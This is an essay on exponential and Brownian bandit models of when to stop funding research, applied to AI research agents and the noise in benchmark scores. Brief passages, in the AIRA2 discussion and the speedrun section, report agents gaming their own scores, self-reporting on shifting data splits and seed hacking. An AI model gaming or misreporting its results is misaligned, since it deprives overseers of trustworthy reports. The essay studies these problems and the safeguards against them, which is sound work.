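# Breakthroughs in exponential bandit models and the noisy progress of AI research agents

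## What is an exponential bandit, and what does it assume about success?

An exponential bandit is a model, common in economics, of someone who must decide how long to keep funding a project that may be worthless. A good project produces successes at random moments, at a constant average rate, while a bad one never produces any. The funder doesn't know which kind the project is and can learn only by trying it. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, and "exponential" from the exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that is equally likely to happen at every moment.

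Economists have treated learning by trial as a bandit problem since a 1974 article by Michael Rothschild. The exponential version became standard after *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) used it to study several parties who learn from one another's trials. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) still calls it the "workhorse model". Other papers have applied it to venture funding, research contracts and races between laboratories.

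The same decision now comes up with AI research agents, systems that propose ideas, write code and run experiments with little supervision. Whoever pays for their computing time has to choose when to stop. The agents usually produce partial results or small gains in a benchmark score rather than one unmistakable success, and some scores can rise without any real improvement. How much the theory helps the person paying depends on how it defines success.

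### One project, two arms

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to search for a new catalyst. The firm is the Principal, which pays for the research and decides how long it may go on. The AI system is the Agent, which does the research. The firm could instead spend the same computing budget on routine work with a known return. That routine work is the safe arm, and the search is the risky arm.

In this example, the safe arm earns s = 1 a month. A good project earns an average of g = 3 a month, because successes worth 6 each arrive at a rate of λ = 0.5 a month, or about one every two months. A bad project earns nothing. The Principal discounts the future at r = 0.1 a month and starts out thinking the project is as likely to be good as bad. For now, the Agent does as it is told and the Principal sees everything, so there is effectively one decision-maker.

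The belief, p, is the probability that the project is good, and Bayes' rule fixes how it moves. Take a short stretch of time dt. A good project produces nothing in that stretch with probability 1 − λdt, and a bad one produces nothing for certain. After an empty stretch the belief is therefore

p(1 − λdt) / (1 − p + p(1 − λdt)).

Subtract the old p, ignore terms in dt squared, and what remains is the law of motion that Keller and colleagues derive:

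dp = −λp(1 − p)dt.

The factor p(1 − p) makes the belief move fastest at one half and slowly when the Principal is nearly sure either way. The odds that the project is good are easier to follow, because they halve about every six weeks without a breakthrough, starting from 1 to 1.

Only a good project can produce a success, so a single success raises the belief to 1, however far it had fallen. The belief then stays there, because the formula gives a change of zero when p = 1.

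| Months without a success | Belief | Expected payoff per month | Chance that a good project would have succeeded by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 78% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 92% |

### When to give up

A Principal who looked only at the immediate return would compare 3p with 1 and stop at the break-even belief s/g, which is one third. The catalyst project reaches that belief after about six weeks without a success. Half of all good projects would still have produced nothing by then, so this Principal would abandon them. Stopping at that point also adds no value, because at a belief of exactly one third, staying forever is worth as much as leaving. The plan is therefore worth 1.5 a month, the same as never stopping.

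It pays to go on for longer because a trial buys information as well as income. Suppose the belief has fallen to p and the Principal is considering one more short stretch before leaving for good. Continuing costs s − gp a month, the safe income forgone less the project's expected earnings. It also brings a success with probability λp a month. After a success the Principal earns g instead of s for ever, a gain worth (g − s)/r. The two sides balance when

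s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

Solving for p, and writing μ for r/λ, gives the cutoff that Keller and colleagues report for a lone decision-maker:

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs).

For the catalyst, the balance is 1 − 3p = 10p, so the cutoff p* is 1/13, or 0.077, far below the break-even belief of 0.33. At the cutoff, the project earns an average of 0.23 a month, 0.77 less than the safe arm. The 3.8% monthly chance of a gain worth 20 is just enough to offset that shortfall.

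A belief of 1/13 means odds of 1 to 12. Falling to that level from even odds takes ln 12 divided by 0.5, or just under 5 months, and then the Principal abandons the project. A good project has a 1 in 12 chance of producing nothing for that long, in which case the Principal drops it and never learns that it was good. Keller and colleagues call this a mistake, and it can happen even under the best policy. Following the policy from the start is worth 1.75 a month. A project that the Principal never stops is worth 1.5, and being able to stop at the right time adds 0.25.

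A less patient Principal gives up sooner. At a discount rate of 0.5 a month, the cutoff rises to 0.2, the trial lasts less than three months, and the Principal drops one good project in four.

Much of the later work gives the Agent its own interests. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) studies an investor and an entrepreneur and finds that funding stops too early, whether or not the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) gives the Agent private information about the project and arrives at another cutoff rule. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) lets the Agent choose secretly between working (pulling the risky arm) and shirking (pulling the safe one).

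Halac and colleagues also show that a more capable Agent should not always get more time. It succeeds sooner on a good project, so each month without a success is stronger evidence that the project is bad. If the Agent in the catalyst example worked twice as fast, with each success still worth 6, the best trial length would fall from five months to four.

### Five assumptions about success

All of these results depend on what happens at the moment of success. The word "breakthrough" combines five assumptions about that moment, and a model can drop some and keep the rest.

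A breakthrough proves that a project is good, because a bad project can never produce one. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limiting case. In one of their examples, a new drug is either highly effective or little better than a placebo. They treat the bad drug as completely ineffective, so the first cure proves that the drug is the effective kind. The jump in belief after a success shrinks quickly if bad projects can also succeed. If they did so at a fifth of the good rate, one success would multiply the odds that a project is good by five, which would raise a belief of 0.5 to 0.83 but a belief of 0.077 only to 0.29.

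Success also arrives all at once. After four months without a catalyst, the Agent has made no partial progress toward one, and the belief is at its lowest just before the discovery. Some real research looks like this. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) opens with the search for planets around other stars, where several teams had scanned the skies since the 1970s without a confirmed find. Michel Mayor began developing a new spectrograph in 1990, and in 1995 he and Didier Queloz found the first exoplanet. By contrast, a Brownian signal is a measure of progress that moves at every instant, with a steady trend plus random noise.

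A sudden success is not necessarily conclusive. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* models a project with two stages. Good and bad projects can both pass the first stage, the good ones at a higher rate, but only good ones can pass the second. Passing the first stage is a discrete event that everyone sees at once, yet it leaves the Principal unsure whether the project is good.

In the 2005 model, all players see every action and outcome. They do too little research because each would rather learn from the others' trials than run more of its own. Renault and colleagues instead hide the outcomes. Two players take turns, and each sees which arm the other pulls but not the payoff. A player who has found nothing may then carry on in the hope that the other will mistake persistence for success and do some of the searching. The players never do less research than they would if outcomes were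 public. In equilibria where neither player randomises, they do at least the socially optimal amount and at most twice that.

Delayed results also do harm. Klein and colleagues study a model in which results are public but arrive after a fixed lag. Without a lag, investors put in everything they have until the belief reaches a threshold, then stop for good. Any lag breaks this pattern. With a long lag, investment stops and restarts because each investor worries that an earlier experiment whose result is still pending will win the race.

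In the main model of Halac and colleagues, everyone observes success, so the Agent can neither fake a breakthrough nor hide one. They then consider an Agent who observes success privately and can disclose it in a form that the Principal can verify. If next month's bonus is sufficiently larger than this month's, an Agent who has already succeeded can gain by idling for a month before announcing the result. The optimal contracts in the article remove that incentive at no cost to the Principal. The Agent still cannot fake a success, because the model assumes that disclosures are verifiable. A footnote in the article mentions a case of fabrication, which this assumption rules out. Herman Rosenblat lost his contract with Penguin Books for a Holocaust memoir when it came out that he had made up his story.

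The last assumption is that the breakthrough is itself what has value. Each success in the catalyst project pays 6, so the same event provides both the evidence and the payoff. Klein and colleagues go further and make the first success the only source of payoff. In the contract model of Halac and colleagues, a success pays the Principal 1. Suppose a film-streaming company hired an Agent to make its recommendations 10% more accurate, and counted reaching that target as the success. The model would not represent whether reaching the target brought the company what it wanted from better recommendations.

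### What the first success ends

Models differ on what happens after a breakthrough. In the model of Keller and colleagues, the first success ends only the learning, and the Principal keeps the project running and continues to collect 3 a month on average. In the contracts of Halac and colleagues, a success removes any need for further effort. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) describes a model of teamwork by Alessandro Bonatti and Johannes Hörner in which the game ends as soon as one partner solves the problem, and every partner benefits equally.

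This matters less than one might expect for a lone decision-maker. If the catalyst yielded a single prize of 26 at its first success instead of a stream of successes, and the firm then returned to its routine work, the cutoff would still be 1/13. The prize is the first lump of 6 plus the 20 by which the project's later income would have exceeded the safe arm's. At a belief of p = 1/13, the monthly success rate of 0.5 times 26 times p equals the safe payoff of 1.

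With a fixed prize, the stopping rule does not depend on the discount rate, as Halac and colleagues point out for their own model. The Agent should continue as long as the chance of success times the prize covers the cost of another period. In the 2005 model, by contrast, a more patient Principal searches for longer because a discovery keeps paying for years.

The two versions also differ when there is reason to doubt a success. If the project continues after the first success, more should follow every couple of months. A real firm would start to doubt the first one if none came, but the model's Principal would not, because a belief of 1 cannot fall. If the first success ends the game, there are no later results to raise that doubt.

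### Why modellers like it

These models appeal largely because they are mathematically tractable, which Hörner and Skrzypacz trace to the fact that, until news arrives, the belief "follows a known path". Stopping at a cutoff in beliefs therefore means stopping on a date that can be calculated in advance, if no news arrives first. The firm with the catalyst project can write a deadline just short of five months into a contract on the first day, without having to keep updating its estimate of its chances.

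Contracts are simple for the same reason. A project that may run for T periods has only T + 1 possible outcomes, because it either succeeds in one of those periods or never succeeds. Halac and colleagues therefore need at most T + 1 payments to describe any contract. If the Principal saw monthly benchmark scores instead, every sequence of scores would be a different history, and a contract could set a different payment for each.

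Because the path is known, the value of the project also solves a first-order differential equation with an explicit solution, which is where the figure of 1.75 comes from. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) notes that the belief moves in one direction until a payoff arrives, so when there are several players, they can switch abruptly between arms without leaving the path of beliefs undefined. Models in which the only news is a breakdown, a failure that reveals a bad project, are tractable in the same way, except that the belief drifts up instead of down. Brownian models are less tractable. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, the pioneering one, published by Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris in 1999, has no closed-form solution for its equilibrium.

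None of this is evidence that research works this way, as some of the modellers acknowledge. Klein and colleagues write that they chose conclusive news "for tractability" and that models of gradual learning may suit research and development well.

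## How noisy are the signs of progress in AI research?

An AI research agent usually judges its progress by a score. It changes a program, runs it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers) and keeps the change if the score rises. Some agents game or invent their results, but even when an agent reports its results honestly, the scores depend partly on luck.

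### A test with 500 questions

Suppose the Agent in the catalyst project writes a program that predicts whether a given compound will work. It tries the program on 500 compounds whose behaviour chemists already know, and the program gets 300 right, or 60%. Another 500 compounds would have given a slightly different score. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the typical distance between the score and the truth, called the standard error, is

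√(p(1 − p)/n).

Here that comes to 2.2 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 64%.

Now the Agent changes the program and scores 62% on a fresh set of 500. Both scores contain error, so their difference has a standard error of 3.1 points, which is larger than the 2-point gain. Suppose a good project would produce a true gain of 2 points and a bad one none. Seeing a 2-point gain then raises the belief that the project is good from 0.50 to only 0.55, whereas a breakthrough would have raised it to 1.

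Adding questions reduces the noise, but slowly. For a true gain of 1 point to be two standard errors above zero, each version would need about 19,000 questions. Testing both versions on the same questions requires fewer questions, because a hard question then lowers both scores. If one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference falls from 3.1 points to 1.4.

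Many popular tests have far fewer than 500 questions. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that AI developers use as a benchmark, has 30. One extra correct answer raises the score by 3 percentage points, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out.

### Running the same thing twice

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently under another random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, after running nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. Independent luck on each question of a 30-question test would produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points, so something else seems to have contributed to the deviations at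 the top of that range.

Other measurements vary less between runs. Over eight runs, *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports standard deviations below 5 points on AIME, below 2 on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, and below 0.5 on everything else. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic language models, each run three times on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The noisiest benchmark had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, while several large ones stayed at 0.2 or below. Random variation between runs seems to be a problem mainly for short tests and for comparisons where the scores are close. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which compares reasoning methods over 30 runs each, the results overlap so much that a single run of each can reverse the ranking.

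Repeated runs on the same questions do not capture the error that comes from the choice of questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below half a point for one model run with three random seeds. The model always chose its most probable next word, which removed most of the randomness. The paper warns against using this small spread to compare models, because the questions were the same each time and the choice of questions is the larger source of error.

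*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark of 1,000 questions implies a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points, but the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. The results differ because the VANTAGE-Bench team reran a finished model, whereas this team retrained the model from the same recipe, changing only the starting values of some parameters and the order of the data. The team concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for it to measure.

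An agent that tries out training recipes faces this second, larger kind of noise. Measuring it requires repeating the same training several times, which *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes as taking too much compute for large models. A substitute that needs less compute is to measure how much the score varies between successive saved versions of the model within one training run.

### The test setup

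Testing a model requires software, called a harness, that gives the model each problem, controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and collects its answers. Changing the harness can affect a model's score much more than changing the random seed.

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes two ways of running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn and scored 13.3%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3%.

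The change also lifted the model past Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, replied that companies could fairly use general-purpose settings open to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He was willing to accept that this could make companies' scores harder to compare, as long as they reported settings and costs clearly.

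ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the adapter by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quoted ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

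Both figures are valid, and rerunning the tests would not make them agree. According to ARC Prize, one shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. A Principal who wants to know whether a new model is better than an old one needs results from the same setup for both. Even then, the answer can depend on a setting such as reasoning effort. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 35.2% with reasoning switched off and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level.

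### Errors in the grader

An answer key can contain mistakes, and a grader that relies on it will then mark some correct answers wrong. On a test of 50 problems, each correct answer marked wrong lowers the model's score by 2 percentage points.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of questions, and correct answers to those questions are marked as failures. Only about 6% of the apparent failures would be correct answers for a model that is right 60% of the time, compared with two thirds for a model that is right 98% of the time. Computer-checked proofs leave far less room for such errors, but most research results do not come in that form.

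Errors can also raise the Agent's score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta built to do machine-learning research. In some cases, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect score whatever the data. If a search keeps whichever solution scores highest, no valid solution can displace that one, and progress stops. One such bug in a thousand attempts is enough to cause this.

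### Picking the best of many

Ordinary luck also accumulates in this way. Suppose the Agent writes 20 variants of the program that predicts catalysts, each with a true accuracy of exactly 60%. It tests each variant on a separate set of 500 compounds and reports the best result. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the Agent can expect to report an accuracy of 64.1%.

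| Variants tried, all truly 60% accurate | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% |
| 20 | 64.1% |
| 100 | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 67.1% |

On a fresh test, the winner's score would fall to 60% on average. If all 20 variants are tested on the same 500 compounds, they share some of the luck, and that shared part can't favour any one of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the expected inflation in the winner's score falls from 4.1 points to 2.9.

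Agents run into this problem on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions in which contestants build models to make predictions from data. An agent can check its attempts on validation data any number of times, but its final result depends on test data it never sees. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Toledo and colleagues, in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of attempts that would have won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain overstates what a better way of choosing could achieve, because picking the highest test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test.

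Such a gap has two possible explanations. The agent may have overfitted in the strict sense, fitting its solutions to quirks of the validation data, or the validation scores may have been too noisy to show which solution was best. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to separate the two. In one version of their system, agents reported their own scores, computed on data splits that they chose themselves and often changed. After 24 hours, their solutions ranked on average at the 57th percentile of the human contestants, and after 72 hours they were no better.

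In the other version, the researchers fixed the data split in advance, hid the answers and scored the results on a separate machine. They also reserved some data only for the final choice. The average rank rose to the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

Choosing the final entry by the same data that guided the agents' search worked almost as well as choosing it by the reserved data, and test results kept improving as the search went on. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, choosing by it should have gone badly. The researchers conclude that noise had caused most of the earlier decline, though they expect that overfitting could still appear with more computing power. Their evidence against overfitting is good, but it is harder to say how much of the improvement came from less noise, because the new procedure also removed some bugs and kept the agents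 from gaming their own scores.

Evidence from other benchmarks also suggests caution about blaming overfitting. An agent could in principle tune its work to a validation set by querying it many times, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the resulting gap stays small in ordinary research. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions shrank for most models as the agents revised their work, whereas overfitting would have widened it.

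*OWE-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of long engineering projects. On one building-design task, agents' scores dropped from the practice cases to the hidden ones by 0.107 more than the scores of the best-known designs did (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that extra drop was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases. On another task, an agent chose between page layouts using test results too noisy to tell them apart.

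Medals on MLE-bench depend on the same noisy score as percentiles, although a medal looks more like a breakthrough because an entry either wins one or doesn't. An entry close to the medal threshold can land on either side by luck. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. After 24 hours, the best version of Meta's system averaged the 82nd percentile and its rival CobraAgent the 73rd, but CobraAgent won medals in 79% of attempts and Meta's system in 72%.

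### How the NanoGPT speedrun handles luck

The rules of some contests account for noise. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model on eight specified graphics processors, trying to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The first record was 45 minutes. By early 2026 it was 96.8 seconds, and *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system cut it to 95.2 seconds. Two earlier AI systems had cut the record by 0.9% and 1.3%.

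With gains this small, an entrant could rerun a program that just misses the limit until a lucky seed gets it under. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, therefore require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. A program whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass less than 1% of the time. *record submissions*, a guide to OpenAI's similar Parameter Golf contest, sets the same statistical standard. That contest scores entries in bits per byte, and a new record must improve on the old one by the equivalent of at least 0.005 nats, the unit of loss in the NanoGPT speedrun.

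In one entrant's account, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), every idea first got a single run, and about a third failed at once. One failed design ran 15% faster but missed the target by 0.04 nats. Most tests of the remaining ideas used eight runs, which reduced the noise to about 0.0014 nats. The failed design's miss was nearly 30 times that, so one run was enough to reject it, but an improvement of 0.001 nats would have been undetectable even with eight.

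AI agents now compete in the speedrun too. Prime Intellect, an AI company that runs them on a version of the contest restricted to training algorithms, says results must clear a noise threshold "to prevent seed hacking". A test at p < 0.01 works well for one entry but not for an agent that can try hundreds. If an agent tests 100 programs that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Rerunning the winner with fresh seeds would bring its chance of passing back to 1%.

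### More code, few more releases

Averaging over more runs does not help when the measure is precise but tracks the wrong thing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted AI tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

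The gains were much smaller at later stages. Developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. IT Brew reports a wider spread for agents that work alongside a developer, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (changes proposed for inclusion in a project) and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

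Their explanation is that people still have to do part of the work, and AI is a poor substitute for them there. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero means neither can replace the other. In a textbook production model with that elasticity and equal weight on both inputs, 180% more AI input with no extra human effort would raise output by 24%, and unlimited AI input would raise it by only 26%. A Principal who paid per commit would therefore see fast progress but get little more finished software.

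### Which part of the breakthrough each signal lacks

| Signal | What the breakthrough model assumes instead | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A gain on a short test or in a single run | A bad project can never produce a success | More questions and more seeds |
| A 1.6% cut in a speedrun record | Success arrives all at once | Tracking the whole run of gains |
| A score that depends on the harness | Everyone sees the same outcome | The same setup for every comparison |
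| A right answer marked wrong | Nobody misses a success | Checking the answer key |
| The best of many attempts | A bad project can never produce a success, and everyone sees every trial | A fresh test of the winner |
| More commits | The success is itself what has value | Counting releases and use |

Most of these signals make good news less convincing. Missed successes also make silence less informative, and in the exponential model, silence lowers the belief. Suppose the grader in the catalyst project overlooks one success in five. The Principal then sees successes from a good project at a rate of 0.4 a month instead of 0.5. If the Principal doesn't know this and gives up as planned after just under five months, the correct belief at that point is 0.12, still well above the cutoff. The chance of dropping a good project rises from 8% to 14%.

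The best score from many attempts is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts there were. A score of 64% from a single variant is fairly good evidence of an improvement on 60%, but if 20 variants were tried, a best score of 64% is expected even when none of them is a real improvement. The Agent has a count of its attempts, but the Principal often sees only the best score.

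## What changes when honest progress is a noisy stream?

Suppose the Agent reports every result it gets, good or bad, so that noise is the only difficulty left. Economists had a model of this case before they had the exponential one. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, gave the risky arm a total payoff X that builds up according to

dX = m dt + σ dB.

Here m is a steady trend, m1 for a good project and m0 for a bad one. B is a Brownian motion, a random path whose next move does not depend on its earlier ones, and σ is the size of the noise. The Principal knows m1, m0 and σ but not which trend the project has.

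In the catalyst example, m1 is 3, m0 is 0 and the safe arm still earns 1 a month. Income now arrives continuously instead of in successes worth 6, and it is sometimes negative. If σ is 6, the first month brings in 3 from a good project or 0 from a bad one, give or take 6 in either case.

The signal-to-noise ratio ψ = (m1 − m0)/σ is then 0.5. After t months, good and bad projects differ by ψ√t standard errors, so at ψ = 0.5 they are two standard errors apart after 16 months. At ψ = 1 this takes four months, and at ψ = 0.2 it takes more than eight years. A firm that tested the old and new versions of a program every month, each on 500 fresh questions, to detect a true gain of 2 percentage points would have a ratio of about 0.65.

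### How the belief moves

The Principal can update the belief from two numbers, the total payoff so far and the time elapsed. After t months, Bayes' rule adds

((m1 − m0)/σ²) × (X − t(m1 + m0)/2)

to the logarithm of the odds that the project is good. With σ = 6, this is (X − 1.5t)/12. The belief therefore rises when the project is earning more than 1.5 a month, halfway between the two trends, and falls when it is earning less. A project that has earned 30 after a year has a belief of 0.73, and one that has earned 6 has a belief of 0.27. The order in which the good and bad months came makes no difference.

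Over a short stretch of time, the same rule becomes

dp = ψp(1 − p)dW,

where dW is the surprise in the latest result, the gap between what the project earned and what the Principal expected, measured in units of the noise. The formula has no steady drift, because today's belief is already the best forecast of tomorrow's. That is also true of the exponential model, but there a slow decline offsets a small chance of a jump to 1. Here the belief moves up and down continually by small amounts.

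The factor p(1 − p) makes the belief move less near 0 and 1, so it can approach certainty but never reach it. The belief in a project can fall from 0.97 to 0.6 after a run of poor months, which cannot happen after a conclusive breakthrough.

### The same cutoff formula with another exponent

The Principal again weighs the cost of a little more research against its benefit. The cost is s − m(p), where m(p) = pm1 + (1 − p)m0 is the project's expected payoff. The benefit now comes from small movements in the belief combined with the freedom to leave, rather than from a jump to certainty. If the belief rises a little, the Principal stays and gains, and if it falls, leaving limits the loss. The project's value, v(p), therefore curves upward as a function of the belief, so random movements in the belief raise the average value.

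Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, give an expression for this benefit in a model that combines Brownian noise with breakthroughs. With one player and no breakthroughs, it is

(ψ²/2r) p²(1 − p)² v″(p).

As long as the Principal continues, v(p) equals m(p) plus this benefit. To solve that equation, try the function u(p) = (1 − p)((1 − p)/p)^ν, for which p²(1 − p)²u″ = ν(ν + 1)u. Then m(p) + Cu(p) is a solution for any constant C, as long as

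ν(ν + 1) = 2r/ψ².

The term m(p) is the value of never stopping, and Cu(p) is the extra value of being able to stop. Two conditions at the cutoff determine the rest. The value there must equal s, because the Principal is indifferent, and its slope must be zero, because otherwise a slightly different cutoff would do better. Eliminating C leaves

p* = ν(s − m0) / ((ν + 1)(m1 − s) + ν(s − m0)).

This is the exponential cutoff with ν replacing μ = r/λ and m0 allowed to be nonzero. The kind of news affects the cutoff only through the exponent.

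| News about the catalyst project | Cutoff | Good projects abandoned | Average time before a bad project is dropped | Value of the plan per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian, ψ = 1 | 0.07 | 7% | 5 months | 1.77 |
| Brownian, ψ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 17% | 14 months | 1.63 |
| Brownian, ψ = 0.2 | 0.24 | 32% | 57 months | 1.52 |
| Conclusive breakthroughs, 0.5 a month | 0.08 | 8% | 5 months | 1.75 |

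The third column follows from the second because, if the project is initially as likely to be good as bad, the chance of abandoning a good project equals the odds at the cutoff, p*/(1 − p*). This holds for whichever kind of news the project produces.

With more noise, the Principal gives up at a higher cutoff, meaning a higher belief that the project is good, because it learns less from further research and the research is worth less. But it takes much longer to reach that cutoff. At ψ = 0.2, the firm drops a third of its good projects and still spends an average of almost five years on each bad one. The option to stop adds only 0.02 to the 1.50 a month that the firm would earn by never stopping. If the noise grew without limit, the cutoff would rise to one third, the break-even belief of a Principal who expects to learn nothing.

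Smooth news is not in itself worse than sudden news. At ψ = 0.91 the exponent is 0.2, as in the exponential example, so the cutoff, the value of the plan and the chance of abandoning a good project are all the same. A Principal watching the noisy stream takes about a month longer on average to rule out a bad project than one who watches an empty record for five months. The two plans are still worth the same because the stopping date varies with the noisy stream, and discounting gives extra weight to the times when the Principal stops early.

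Cohen and Solan (2014) proved in *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes* that this holds much more widely. A Lévy process is any random path whose changes over equal stretches of time are independent and follow the same distribution. It can combine a trend, Brownian noise and jumps of many sizes. For a lone decision-maker, the best policy is again a cutoff, which depends on the news only through a single number. Less informative news raises the cutoff and lowers the value.

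The result also covers an Agent that produces both a noisy score and an occasional breakthrough. If the catalyst project had conclusive breakthroughs at a rate of 0.5 a month and a Brownian score with ψ = 0.5, with the same average payoffs as before, the cutoff would be 0.063. With the breakthroughs alone it is 0.077, so the noisy score lowers the cutoff only a little.

Cohen and Solan make two assumptions that are harder to accept. The first is that the noise is equally large for good and bad projects. Otherwise, an observer who saw the whole path could measure the noise and immediately tell which kind of project it was. A firm that sees one score a month could not do that, but it could still learn something from how much the scores vary, which the formula ignores. The second assumption is that jumps of every size are at least as frequent in good projects as in bad ones, which rules out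 failures that are evidence of a bad project.

The trend must also be constant. Research on a benchmark often slows as the easy gains run out, as it did in the NanoGPT speedrun. A Principal who expected a steady trend would read an ordinary slowdown as evidence of a bad project.

### When to call it a success

In this model, the Principal can keep a promising project running forever without calling it a success. Real firms often have to decide at some point whether a project has succeeded, because they must publish the result, pay a bonus or build a factory. When the signal is noisy, someone has to choose a threshold for success, which a conclusive breakthrough would make unnecessary.

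Suppose the firm declares success when the belief reaches 0.95 and gives up, as before, when it falls to 0.147. At ψ = 0.5, this means the firm declares success when its total earnings are 35 above a line that rises by 1.5 a month, and gives up when they are 21 below it.

Since the belief has no drift, the chance of reaching the upper limit first is

(0.5 − 0.147) / (0.95 − 0.147) = 0.44.

About 84% of good projects pass, and so do 4.4% of bad ones. The bad projects that pass make up 2.2% of all projects and one in twenty of those that pass.

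Checking the belief every day does not make errors more likely. Even if the firm never gave up, a bad project that started at even odds would have a 1 in 19 chance, or 5.3%, of ever reaching odds of 19 to 1. But a firm that ran an ordinary significance test every day and stopped at the first positive result would pass a far larger share of bad projects than the test's nominal error rate.

A stricter threshold delays decisions. At 0.99, only 0.8% of bad projects pass, but the average good project takes 28 months to reach a decision instead of 17. More noise also delays decisions but has little effect on the share of false successes. At ψ = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.95, 3.6% of bad projects pass, and a good project takes an average of seven years to reach either limit.

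These error rates hold only if the firm's assumptions are right. The starting belief matters because it is part of the belief the firm compares with the threshold. If the firm starts at 0.5 but only one project in ten is good, about a third of its declared successes will be bad projects. A mistaken starting belief cannot have this effect when breakthroughs are conclusive.

An error about the noise does more damage. Suppose σ is 6 but the firm thinks it is 3, so it treats every result as stronger evidence than it is. It then declares success for 31% of bad projects and abandons 36% of good ones. A firm doing AI research could plausibly make an error this large if it counts only the sampling error of its benchmark and forgets the variation between training runs.

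### Breakthroughs that bad projects can also produce

*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) covers a case between these two, in which news still arrives in jumps but no single jump proves that a project is good. Good projects succeed at rate λ1 and bad ones at a lower but positive rate λ0. Each success multiplies the odds that the project is good by λ1/λ0, and between successes the belief drifts down, more slowly than it would if bad projects never succeeded. If successes were very frequent and each carried little information, the path of the belief would look Brownian.

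The cutoff formula is the same again. With one player, the exponent μ now solves

r + λ0 − μ(λ1 − λ0) = λ0(λ0/λ1)^μ.

Suppose bad catalyst projects succeed at a rate of 0.1 a month, a fifth of the rate for good ones, while the average payoffs stay at 3 for good projects and 0 for bad ones. The exponent is then 0.36 and the cutoff is 0.12. The Principal drops 13% of good projects, compared with 8% when a success proves that a project is good.

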